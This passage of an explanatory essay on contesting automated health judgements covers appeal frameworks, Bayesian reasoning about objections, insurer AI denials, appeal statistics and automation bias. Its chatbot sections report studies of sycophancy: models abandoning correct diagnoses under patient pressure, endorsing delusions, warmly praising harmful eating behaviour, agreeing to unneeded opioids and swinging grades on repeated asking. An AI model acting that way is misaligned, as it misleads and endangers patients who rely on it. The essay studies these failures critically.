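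Kerly and Bull's students had simpler requests. They wanted to know why the program disagreed with them, and some wanted to see how many answers they had got right or wrong. An explanation alone would not have satisfied the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed about holiday rentals, so the right design seems to depend on what is at stake. Nadia would probably be happy with a button that replaced "stressed" with "delighted" everywhere. But if her employer used the scores to decide whether she could return to work, she would want a person to hear her case and answer by a deadline.

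### Checklists and scores for whole systems

A system can include several of these designs and still be hard to contest. Alfrink and colleagues therefore combined recommendations from earlier research to cover the whole life of a system. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists the five features and six practices they identified.

The features belong to the system itself:

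- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over automated decisions
- explanations of how the system behaves
- ways to request human review and intervention
- tools that let decision subjects or third parties scrutinise the system

A safeguard on Nadia's watch might stop the app from sending a disputed score to the coach. Interactive control would let her make corrections and adjustments, and a tool for scrutiny might let a consumer group test the score on people at weddings.

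The practices are for organisations to carry out. Developers should put safeguards in place beforehand, check quality during development and after release, have strategies for reducing risks, and submit to third-party oversight. The remaining practice is an "agonistic" approach to development, which treats conflict between the people affected as useful and gives them a way to argue about the design. For example, Nadia, her employer and the coach might disagree about whether the coach should see stress scores, which they couldn't settle with a button on the watch.

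The framework is useful in showing that an appeal form is only one part of a contestable system. However, it was written for automated decisions in general and doesn't specify how much of each feature is enough. It also gives no special place to first-person authority, so a company could follow all six practices and still let its model's output override people's own accounts of whether they were happy. And because the list was synthesized from the literature, it is not evidence that a system with all five features corrects more mistakes than one with two.

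*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira et al., 2025) presents the Contestability Assessment Scale, which combines more than twenty quantitative criteria. Moreira and colleagues apply it to case studies from several fields to show where existing systems fall short. A scale like this could help a hospital compare two products or show a developer what a system lacks.

A single total score can also hide a failure on the most important criteria. Suppose an assessor scores a stress app from 0 to 1 on each of 20 equally weighted criteria. The app gets full marks on 18, including clear explanations and good records, but zero for letting anyone change a result and zero for telling third parties about changes. It averages 0.9 even though users can't contest a result. Requiring a minimum score on those two criteria would prevent this. It would also be worth checking the scale against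 outcomes by planting known errors in a system and counting how many users get them corrected on the screen, in the record and in any copy sent to a coach.

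## When a system should not give way

An app that deleted every label its users disputed would remove many mistakes, but also many correct labels. A system reconsiders a result when it examines it again along with whatever the user has added, and then either keeps or changes it. It gives way when it changes the result simply because the user objected. A user whose label disappears after she complains can't tell which of these happened. The difference shows over thousands of cases, because a system that reconsiders changes wrong results far more often than right ones.

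### How much an objection proves

An objection is evidence. Its strength depends on how often people object when the software is right about them, and how often they object when it is wrong:

posterior odds = prior odds × (share of correctly flagged people who object ÷ share of wrongly flagged people who object)

The invented depression app correctly flags 80 of its 1,000 users and wrongly flags 135. Suppose 40% of the correctly flagged users and 90% of the wrongly flagged users object. The prior odds (before an objection) that a flagged user is depressed are 80 to 135, or about 0.59. Multiplying them by 0.4/0.9 gives posterior odds (after an objection) of about 0.26, which is a probability of 21%.

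| | Depressed | Not depressed | Chance of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged users | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| Those who object | 32 | 121.5 | 21% |
| Those who don't | 48 | 13.5 | 78% |

The objection is useful evidence, but 21% of the users who object are still depressed, twice the rate among all the app's users. If the app deleted the flag of everyone who objected, it would remove 121.5 false flags on average and 32 correct ones. It would then find 48 of every 100 depressed users instead of 80. A better response would be to stop telling these users that they are probably depressed, and to offer them a clinical interview.

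A user's failure to dispute a label is also evidence, but only if the user has seen the label and knows they can dispute it. Many people defer to a machine's judgement of their feelings, which would lower the 78%.

If both groups object equally often, whether at 5% or 95%, the fraction equals 1 and the objection carries no information. A company therefore needs to know both rates, which it could estimate by offering interviews to a random sample of flagged users, including those who never complained.

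### Illness, fear and denial

Illnesses other than mania can also lead people to reject a correct result. Some people with anorexia, for example, don't recognise how dangerous their low weight is. But denial is not necessarily a sign of illness. In *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Slack and Barclay (2023) warn that clinicians may treat it as one when patients dispute conclusions drawn from their phones or watches. They recount the case of a young man in a Munich hospital who said he was related to the Soviet leader. His psychiatrist took this for a delusion, but it was true.

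The odds rule shows why denial should not be treated as a symptom. Suppose that everyone who has an illness denies it. Nearly everyone who doesn't have it will also deny it, say 95%. The ratio is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so a denial raises the chance of illness from 37% to only 38%. Denial is therefore almost no evidence of illness, even when everyone who is ill denies it. It isn't evidence of health either, so the system has no reason to change its result, and someone has to look for other evidence.

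Doctors assessing anorexia can use weight, pulse and blood tests. A heavy drinker and a moderate one may both insist that they drink moderately, but a blood test can help tell them apart. Kathryn, whom an opioid risk score misjudged, denied misusing drugs, but someone who did misuse them might have said the same. The vets' prescriptions for her dogs were better evidence than her denial because others could check them.

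Slack and Barclay mention similar explanations for misleading phone data, such as a phone left on a table or a broken leg that keeps a patient at home. The broken leg explains why he stopped going out, so his staying in is no longer much reason to think he is ill, though the injury doesn't prove that he is well.

People also reject results because they are afraid of them. Someone with cancer and someone without it are about equally likely to say that the diagnosis would destroy their life. The remark should affect how a doctor breaks the news and plans treatment, but not the diagnosis.

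Slack and Barclay propose that digital results about mental illness should at most start a conversation with the person, and should never be the only grounds for detention or compulsory treatment. In a study they cite, a system that used phone data to predict relapses of schizophrenia had a sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 75%, so many of the patients who disputed its warnings would have been right. They also describe the opposite case, in which someone in crisis asks for help but an algorithm rates their need as low. It is usually wiser for the system to give way then, because an unnecessary assessment does much less harm than a missed crisis.

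### Chatbots that give up right answers

Chatbot users can dispute any answer by typing a reply, whereas most apps need a separate button or form for this. The danger is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. A chatbot wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died of his cancer.

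Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Each model read a patient's symptoms and listed the five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then objected three times without adding any medical facts. On average, the models made the patient's false belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the disease was invented, Gemma-3-27B adopted it in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

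The models often changed their diagnosis in response to vague doubt. When the patient kept asking whether the model was sure, without suggesting an alternative, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations, compared with about 16% when the patient asked only practical questions. No real patients took part, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

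A model that never changed its diagnosis would get a perfect score on such a test, so it also matters whether a model changes a wrong diagnosis when the patient is right. In exam-style cases where patients named the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7% of conversations. Its first diagnosis was wrong in about 40% of conversations, so it switched in roughly one in six of the cases where it should have. Llama-3.1-8B switched in nearly three-quarters of such cases, but it also abandoned about four-fifths of its correct diagnoses when patients suggested a plausible wrong one.

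*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures both switches from a right answer to a wrong one, which it calls "regressive sycophancy", and switches from a wrong answer to a right one, which it calls "progressive sycophancy". The second term is unfortunate, since a contestable system ought to accept valid corrections.

*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of ten models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The researchers asked yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research, then objected four times with increasing force. GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its right answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. Its first answers were right 70.9% of the time, but those it kept through all four objections were right only about 47% of the time, so a user who took its persistence as a sign that it was right would have been misled.

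Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, as it was more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, though it changed most of both. Some of the changes were only to "maybe", which is less serious than a reversal.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on how well they distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. In one experiment, a model first had to reject a wrong answer by choosing "none of the above". It then received a new suggestion, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. These are three of the results on difficult cases from medical journals:

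| Model | Accepted a right suggestion | Accepted a wrong suggestion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 20.1% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 53.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 47.2% | 47.2% | 1.0 |

The ratio is the factor by which the model's agreement should multiply the odds that the suggestion is right. For Qwen 3 the ratio is 1, so the model's agreement was no evidence that the suggestion was right. Users are unlikely to know this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational user will be misled if she treats a chatbot's reply as independent evidence when the chatbot based it on her own hypothesis. She can become more confident without learning anything new.

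Making models more resistant to correction is a poor remedy for sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that came with a suggested answer, which was right for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user, and only 27% when they came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Instructing models to resist the user also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

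Sonnet 5 seems to give way easily in this test, yet it adopted only 10.7% of the plausible but wrong diagnoses suggested by patients in Manoranjan and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions and different mixes of right and wrong suggestions, so we can't learn much about a model from a single sycophancy rate. *BASIL* (2025) offers a better standard by comparing how far a model changes its estimate with how far it should under Bayes' rule. Training models towards that standard reduced both sycophancy and errors in updating.

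### Sympathy without agreement

In conversations about mental health, a chatbot can harm users by agreeing with them, even when they haven't asked for a diagnosis. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) describes "implicit sycophancy", in which a reply sounds caring but supports a harmful belief. For example, a chatbot might warmly praise the self-discipline of a user with anorexia who has skipped dinner. Language models that grade such replies may miss the problem because they can score the kind tone highly.

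Clinicians' rule for people with delusions is to accept that the distress is real without endorsing the belief. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models followed this rule in 4,200 simulated conversations. The simulated users became increasingly distressed, and some had a delusion, such as believing they were a messiah. When users had a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed it to some extent in fewer than 5% of their replies. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller models.

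The models recognised distress about equally well in both kinds of conversation, but some were much less likely to direct deluded users to help. Prompting them to assess the user's distress before replying did not make them endorse fewer delusions. Prompting them to assess whether the user was deluded and then plan a response worked better, although the weakest models were also unreliable at recognising delusions.

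*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in logs of real conversations attributed grand significance to the user. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. The logs came from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is among users in general.

### A grade that changes when asked again

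A result can also change without any objection or new evidence. In January 2026, a Washington Post columnist gave ten years of Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health, then open only to people from a waiting list, and asked it to grade his heart health. He got an F, as he describes in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His doctor said his risk of a heart attack was very low, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called the chatbot's analysis "baseless".

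When the columnist asked whether he really deserved a failing grade, the chatbot apologised that the grade had "felt harsh" and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D in light of the new evidence. But when he repeated the question several times, the grade swung between F and B. Anthropic's Claude gave him grades between C and B-minus. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings, and Anthropic said that some variation was inherent in chatbots.

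He had good grounds for contesting the F. The chatbot relied heavily on the watch's estimate of his fitness, which independent researchers have found to be 13% too low on average, and his recorded resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch. A proper review would have dealt with those problems, whereas asking again only gave him another grade from the same erratic process.

Suppose a system is equally likely to give a grade of F, D, C or B each time a user asks. Someone who asks five times has a 76% chance of getting at least one B, and if he stops when he gets it, he may think he has won the argument. An anxious user might instead remember an F. A developer could prevent both by calculating the grade with a fixed method, showing how uncertain it is, and changing it only when the data or the method changes.

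### When it pays to object

People have more reason to object when a benefit depends on the result. Suppose an insurer gave a discount to users whom the depression app had not flagged. Perhaps 85% of the correctly flagged users would now object, along with 95% of the wrongly flagged ones. An objection would then lower the chance that a flagged user was depressed only from 37% to 35%, although most objectors would still be right.

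The insurer would need evidence that people who are well can get more easily than people who are depressed. If a clinical interview as accurate as the one in Ruth's case found no depression in one of these objectors, that person's chance of being depressed would fall from 35% to about 6%.

A chatbot would be a poor judge of such claims. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials in which users made false medical claims to five models. When users challenged a correct answer, the models gave in to 9.0% of those who said they were physicians and 5.1% of laypeople. Invented sources made the models more likely to give in if users cited them in their first message, but less likely if users cited them after the model had answered. A system that asks for a doctor's report should therefore get it from the clinic, or at least check that it is genuine.

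Patients may also press for treatment they shouldn't have. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients tried to persuade 20 models to depart from medical guidelines. The models agreed to 38.8% of requests for unnecessary scans and 25.0% of requests for opioids. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test of 600 five-turn conversations, includes demands for medication. It found that careful prompting only partly prevented unsafe agreement.

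A patient who stands to gain from an objection may still be right, and an insurer has a financial reason to call objections strategic. In Manoranjan and colleagues' study, the most persuasive patients claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed. The models adopted these patients' false beliefs in 43.0% of conversations. People who really have rare diseases often tell the same story, so a system that learned to distrust it would fail them. The system should instead ask for the test that could confirm the disease.

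### Alerts that can't wait

Some systems have to act before anyone can settle a dispute. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, H the harm of ignoring a true alert, and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting does less harm on average if pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p > C/(C + H).

If ignoring a true alert is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call, the call is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than about a 2% chance of being true. An objection that lowers that chance from 37% to 21% shouldn't stop the call. But if detaining someone who is well is as bad as failing to detain someone in danger, the chance must be above 50%, so the same alert does not justify detention. A system that treats "act on the alert" as a single choice can therefore make too few phone calls and send the police too often.

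The person's reply can still matter in an emergency. A watch that detects a hard fall can sound an alarm and wait a minute before calling an ambulance, so that a wearer who has only dropped it can cancel the call. But someone confused by a head injury might tap "I'm fine" too, so the watch could alert a relative to the fall even after the wearer cancels.

### What caution costs people who are right

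A system that doesn't give way at once will delay some corrections that should have been immediate. Keeping both views on record is a small burden on the company, but it leaves a woman who is well with a disputed sign of depression in her file. Slack and Barclay cite the argument that psychiatric diagnoses are "sticky", because a past diagnosis affects how clinicians interpret everything that follows. An expiry date on the disputed label would limit the damage.

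Asking a person for new evidence takes time and perhaps money, and people without a doctor may have no way to get it. It can also mean giving up privacy. One columnist had to hand over his medical records to get a better grade, although the problem was partly how the chatbot had used his watch data. A company should first check its own records for mistakes and, when the stakes are high, pay for any test it requires.

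Lowering the stated confidence from 37% to 21% after an objection is honest, but a vague warning can be harder to dismiss than a definite one, because almost nothing can refute "you may be at risk" the way a blood test can refute "you have diabetes". The number also has to reflect how certain the system is. The models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Six of them gave an average of 4.6 to the diagnoses they were internally least certain of and 4.9 to those they were most certain of. A chatbot that lowered such a rating just because someone complained would still be giving way, only gradually.

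It is often better to separate the label from its consequences. The depression app could keep a disputed flag but not send it to the insurer until a clinician had confirmed it. This does little harm to a user who is well, provided that the app does not share the flag before then. It doesn't help a patient who is contesting the consequence itself, such as a refusal of rehabilitation, because she needs the care during the dispute. Her treatment should usually continue until the dispute is resolved.

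When the provisional action is a restriction, the person bears the full burden of it until the review. Suppose a bus company takes a driver off the road because software has detected signs of seizures, but he is healthy. Keeping him off the road for a day until a medical examination is reasonable, since his passengers could die if the alert were right. If the examination takes three weeks to arrange, he could lose most of a month's wages over a false alarm. The company should pay him until the review, which would also give it a reason to hold the review quickly.

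## Appeals and human review in health coverage

Most Americans can appeal a health insurer's refusal to pay for their care, and enough have done so to show what a formal right to contest achieves. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a brief from June 2026, describes John, who is in his early sixties and had surgery on both shoulders. His insurer paid for physical therapy after the first operation but not after the second, a year later. John suspects that insurers refuse at first to see who will fight, and he wants his therapist to resubmit the request and "make a better case".

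### From a request to an outside review

Insurers often require a doctor's office to get approval, called prior authorization, before it provides expensive care. The office sends a request with medical records, and software may screen it before anybody reads it. Some programs approve requests that clearly meet the rules and pass the others to a clinician. EviCore, which screens requests for insurers, can adjust an algorithm to send more or fewer requests to its doctors. According to ProPublica, sending more requests to the doctors makes denials more likely, so human review at this stage does not necessarily help the patient.

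A patient or doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider a denial, which is called an internal appeal. If the insurer still refuses, someone outside the company may review the case. Whether this happens automatically depends on the type of insurance. Medicare is the federal programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, and more than half of those enrolled get their benefits through private plans called Medicare Advantage. When one of these plans upholds its own denial, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, notes that there is no such automatic review in two other large markets, the private Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and the marketplaces where people buy their own insurance.

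People with private insurance, including most of those insured through an employer, can request an outside review, and the insurer must accept the outcome. But federal rules limit this right to disputes about medical necessity. That was the reason for only 5% of denials in one study cited by the Commonwealth Fund. Karen Pollitz, who helped draft the rules, told ProPublica that lobbying had weakened them and that the health plan gets to hire the reviewers.

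### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In 2023, the families of two dead members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company over nH Predict, software from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the software overrode doctors' decisions (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). They also allege that more than 90% of appeals against claim denials succeeded, as did more than 80% of appeals against prior authorization denials (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). UnitedHealth disputes the allegations and denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

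The court has not yet ruled on that dispute, but it has narrowed the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts that Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. He let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith. Those claims depend on whether the company kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The families could therefore win without showing that nH Predict was wrong about anyone, and showing that it was often wrong might not be enough.

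On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth must also produce records from its internal AI review board, and records since 2017 of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care. It can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, because the judge was not persuaded that they matter to a contract claim. The families may therefore learn how the company used nH Predict without getting the kind of access Stewart wants people to have, which would let them test it.

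The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but UnitedHealth may have changed other policies in those years, and the documents are partly meant to show what caused the increase. The case was still in its preparatory stages on September 1, 2026, when the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until October 14 to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

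### Medicare's trial of AI screening

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 it began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers 13 services, including spinal injections and skin substitutes, and a private vendor in each state uses AI to assess the requests. The trial could affect about 6.4 million people and will run through 2031, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

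Medicare has reason to check some of these services, since its spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, leading the health department's inspector general to warn of fraud. Software can also speed up approvals. The chief executive of Humata Health, Oklahoma's vendor, told KFF Health News that 88% of requests whose clinical data support approval get an "immediate yes" (*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). That figure excludes patients whose data the software misreads or never receives.

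Medicare says vendors should answer requests within 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the trial's records and obtained about 1,000 pages, which show that vendors missed this target for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Senator Maria Cantwell's office, using hospital association data, reported that patients at 16 hospitals in Washington state were waiting two to four times as long for procedures in the trial. The Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reported that authorizations that once took one to three days were taking 15 to 20. Cantwell opposes the trial, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, but the vendors' own status reports also describe delays.

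Reports differ on how many requests the vendors have denied. EFF says that two of them denied over 20,000 in the first three months, whereas Terzo, citing the same release, gives 5,944 denials by two vendors. The counts may cover different vendors or use different definitions of a denial. EFF also says that one company, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. Medicare chose these services because it suspected overuse, so a high denial rate does not prove that the denials were wrong.

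Some denials look like mistakes. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that a denial cited numbness although he had documented four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a denial that referred to the mid-back. Doctors suspect that AI garbled the records, but a hurried person could have made either mistake. Humata's chief executive said he hadn't heard of any such errors.

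The payment scheme makes a good appeals process more important. Medicare pays vendors a share of the spending they prevent, up to 20% according to Terzo, but nothing for a denial that is reversed on appeal. EFF found that low scores for timeliness and accuracy reduce a vendor's pay by only 5% to 10%. In 2022, patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals. At the same rates, vendors in the trial would lose their fee on about 2% of denials.

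The formal appeal also comes late. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026), if a vendor refuses a request, Medicare denies the later claim for payment, and the doctor can then appeal that denial. A provider therefore has to give the treatment, and risk not being paid, before the usual appeals process can begin, so the right to appeal does little to help a patient who is still waiting for a spinal injection. If the doctor skips the request and sends in the claim, the same vendor reviews it.

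### How many people appeal and how many win

Figures on appeals are available for most kinds of coverage, but nobody has published separate figures for denials that involved AI, and WISeR is too new to have any. KFF Health News cites a survey, released in 2025 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, in which 84% of commercial insurers used AI tools, though insurers have consistently said they don't use AI to deny requests.

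KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* shows that people in marketplace plans appeal far less often and usually lose. The marketplace figures are for claims, many of which insurers deny for administrative reasons. New federal rules also required insurers to publish prior authorization data for 2025, and the table includes KFF's averages for the largest companies.

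| Coverage | Year | Denials appealed | Appeals that changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not published | 43% |
| Marketplace plans, claims | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |

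The 2025 figure of 67% covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the fall from 80.7% doesn't mean that Medicare Advantage appeals became harder to win. Bloomberg's journalists analysed the same 2025 disclosures from five big insurers and found that patients who appealed won about half the time, and nine times out of ten in some plans. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, summarises their analysis in *Half of Denials Get Reversed*.

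The Commonwealth Fund's survey suggests that people object much more often than insurers' records indicate. Of 4,589 privately insured adults, 21% said that they or a family member had been refused coverage for recommended care in the past year, and about half of those had challenged the refusal. People probably remember the refusals that mattered to them, whereas insurers' records include many small claims that nobody noticed. Some respondents may also have counted a complaint by phone as a challenge. Among those who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% got the care their doctor had recommended, a quarter got approval for different care, and a third got neither.

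Outside reviewers reverse many of the denials that insurers have already upheld. In New York, they overturned the denial in 46.7% of 51,394 cases between 2019 and 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. But Marketplace members took only about 4% of their failed internal appeals to an outside reviewer in 2024.

### Why reversal rates are not error rates

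The reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, so a high rate doesn't prove that most denials are wrong, though it is often taken as proof. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100, and the insurer judges every appeal correctly and reverses 80. The reversal rate is 80%, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because the other 900 were never appealed.

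| | Appealed | Not appealed | All denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Fewest that could be wrong | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Most that could be wrong | 80 | 900 | 980 |

If patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 80 of those appeals, between 8% and 98% of the denials were wrong. The share is 8% if patients appealed only when they had a strong case and the other 900 denials were all right. It is 98% if the other 900 patients were too ill or discouraged to appeal and all of their denials were wrong. In general, if a is the share of denials appealed and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of wrong denials lies between ar and ar + (1 − a). For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the range is 9% to 98%.

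The complaint against UnitedHealth described the alleged reversals as a 90% error rate, and also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, the 90% rate covers only those few members and is almost no evidence about the rest.

Real appeals are not always judged correctly, so even the 8% is uncertain. Some overturned denials were reasonable given the evidence the insurer had. One Illinois medical practice told Bloomberg that about 60% of the appeals it won involved missing records or other administrative problems. Insurers may also give in for reasons unrelated to the patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities were appealed, and 95% of those appeals succeeded. The insurers may have been routinely refusing necessary care, or they may have preferred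 to pay in the few cases where someone objected because losing before an independent reviewer would hurt their public quality ratings.

The 95% figure covers many insurers and doesn't separate out denials that involved AI, so it doesn't measure the performance of nH Predict, the software UnitedHealth uses for patients in skilled nursing facilities.

Estimating an error rate requires reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. For a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage, the health department's inspector general reviewed 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, more than eight in ten appeals succeeded. An insurer can therefore reverse most of the denials that patients appeal even when most of its denials are justified under the rules. The sample is old and small, and 13% of several million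 denials would still affect many people. A similar review of denials that involved AI would reveal more about the software than any reversal rate does.

### Why few people appeal

In the Commonwealth Fund survey, people who hadn't appealed a denial often doubted that they had the right to or didn't know whom to contact. Many also thought an appeal would make no difference. Given the success rates of appeals, some of them were probably too pessimistic, but an individual patient sees only the refusal letter, not those rates.

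Illness makes every step of an appeal harder. In the inspector general's more recent data, a denial delayed specialised care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average. Some of these patients had strokes or brain injuries. Someone in that condition can hardly compare a discharge plan with an insurer's criteria, and not everyone has a relative who can do it for them. Zachary's book *We the Patients* is meant to teach people how the system works, but some patients will be too ill to read it.

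Appeals also take time. Sally, a woman in her forties whose insurer refused to pay for a breast ultrasound, left voicemails and waited two or three days for a reply. Nearly 80% of people who had received a decision on a prior authorization appeal had waited at least two weeks. Some patients in the focus groups said that, while the insurer was still deciding, their doctor's office had threatened to send their debts to collectors. Oscar, a man in his thirties, paid for his disputed lab tests because he feared damaging his credit.

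Mary, who is in her twenties, stopped going back to the doctor about an unresolved problem because she expected her insurer to refuse to cover it again. Resignation explains her decision as well as helplessness does, since she had good reason to expect another bill.

An insurer can benefit from all of this without planning it. In 2024, nobody appealed 88.5% of Medicare Advantage plans' denials, so those denials would have stood even if every appeal had succeeded. Miranda Yaver, who studies health policy at the University of Pittsburgh, told KFF Health News that prior authorization saves insurers money partly by making patients wait and inconveniencing them. According to an interview in the Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026), marginalised patients suffer the most from denials.

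Critics often object that relying on appeals burdens patients, and some of that work could shift to others. Medicare Advantage already sends upheld denials to outside review without the patient having to ask, and other insurance markets could do the same. Consumer assistance programmes help people appeal in 31 states and the District of Columbia, although federal funding for them has ended. Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021.

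### Whether reviewers correct the software

Medicare says a qualified clinician must review every denial in the WISeR trial. This review protects patients only if the clinician is willing and able to disagree. In 2023, the journalists Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on 300,000 automated denials in two months. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to check a medical record. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests and that patients had already received the care.

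Reviewers with more time may still follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

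Explanations and training have not solved the problem. Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them what the model had relied on did not significantly help. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan who had been taught about AI diagnosed cases with a chatbot's advice. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice.

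People judge software's recommendations better when they have information that the software lacks. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The call workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They could compare each score with the caller's account and other records. An appeal can give an insurance reviewer the same advantage if it includes a new scan or a letter from the patient's doctor. A reviewer who sees only the original file and the software's recommendation has much less to check the recommendation against.

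None of these experiments involved insurance reviewers, whose employers may also want them to agree with the software. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation within 1% of the number of days nH Predict projected. If that is right, even an employee who trusted her own judgement had a reason to follow the projection. The performance evaluations covered by the court's order could show whether anyone lost a bonus or a job for disagreeing with the tool.

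In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms easier to adopt and shifts the blame to the people overseeing them. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

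His criticism applies well to a clinician who approves denials all day, but less well to an outside reviewer who reads a patient's new evidence. The New York reversals show that such reviewers often disagree with insurers. It is unknown whether they would disagree as often with a confident recommendation from software.

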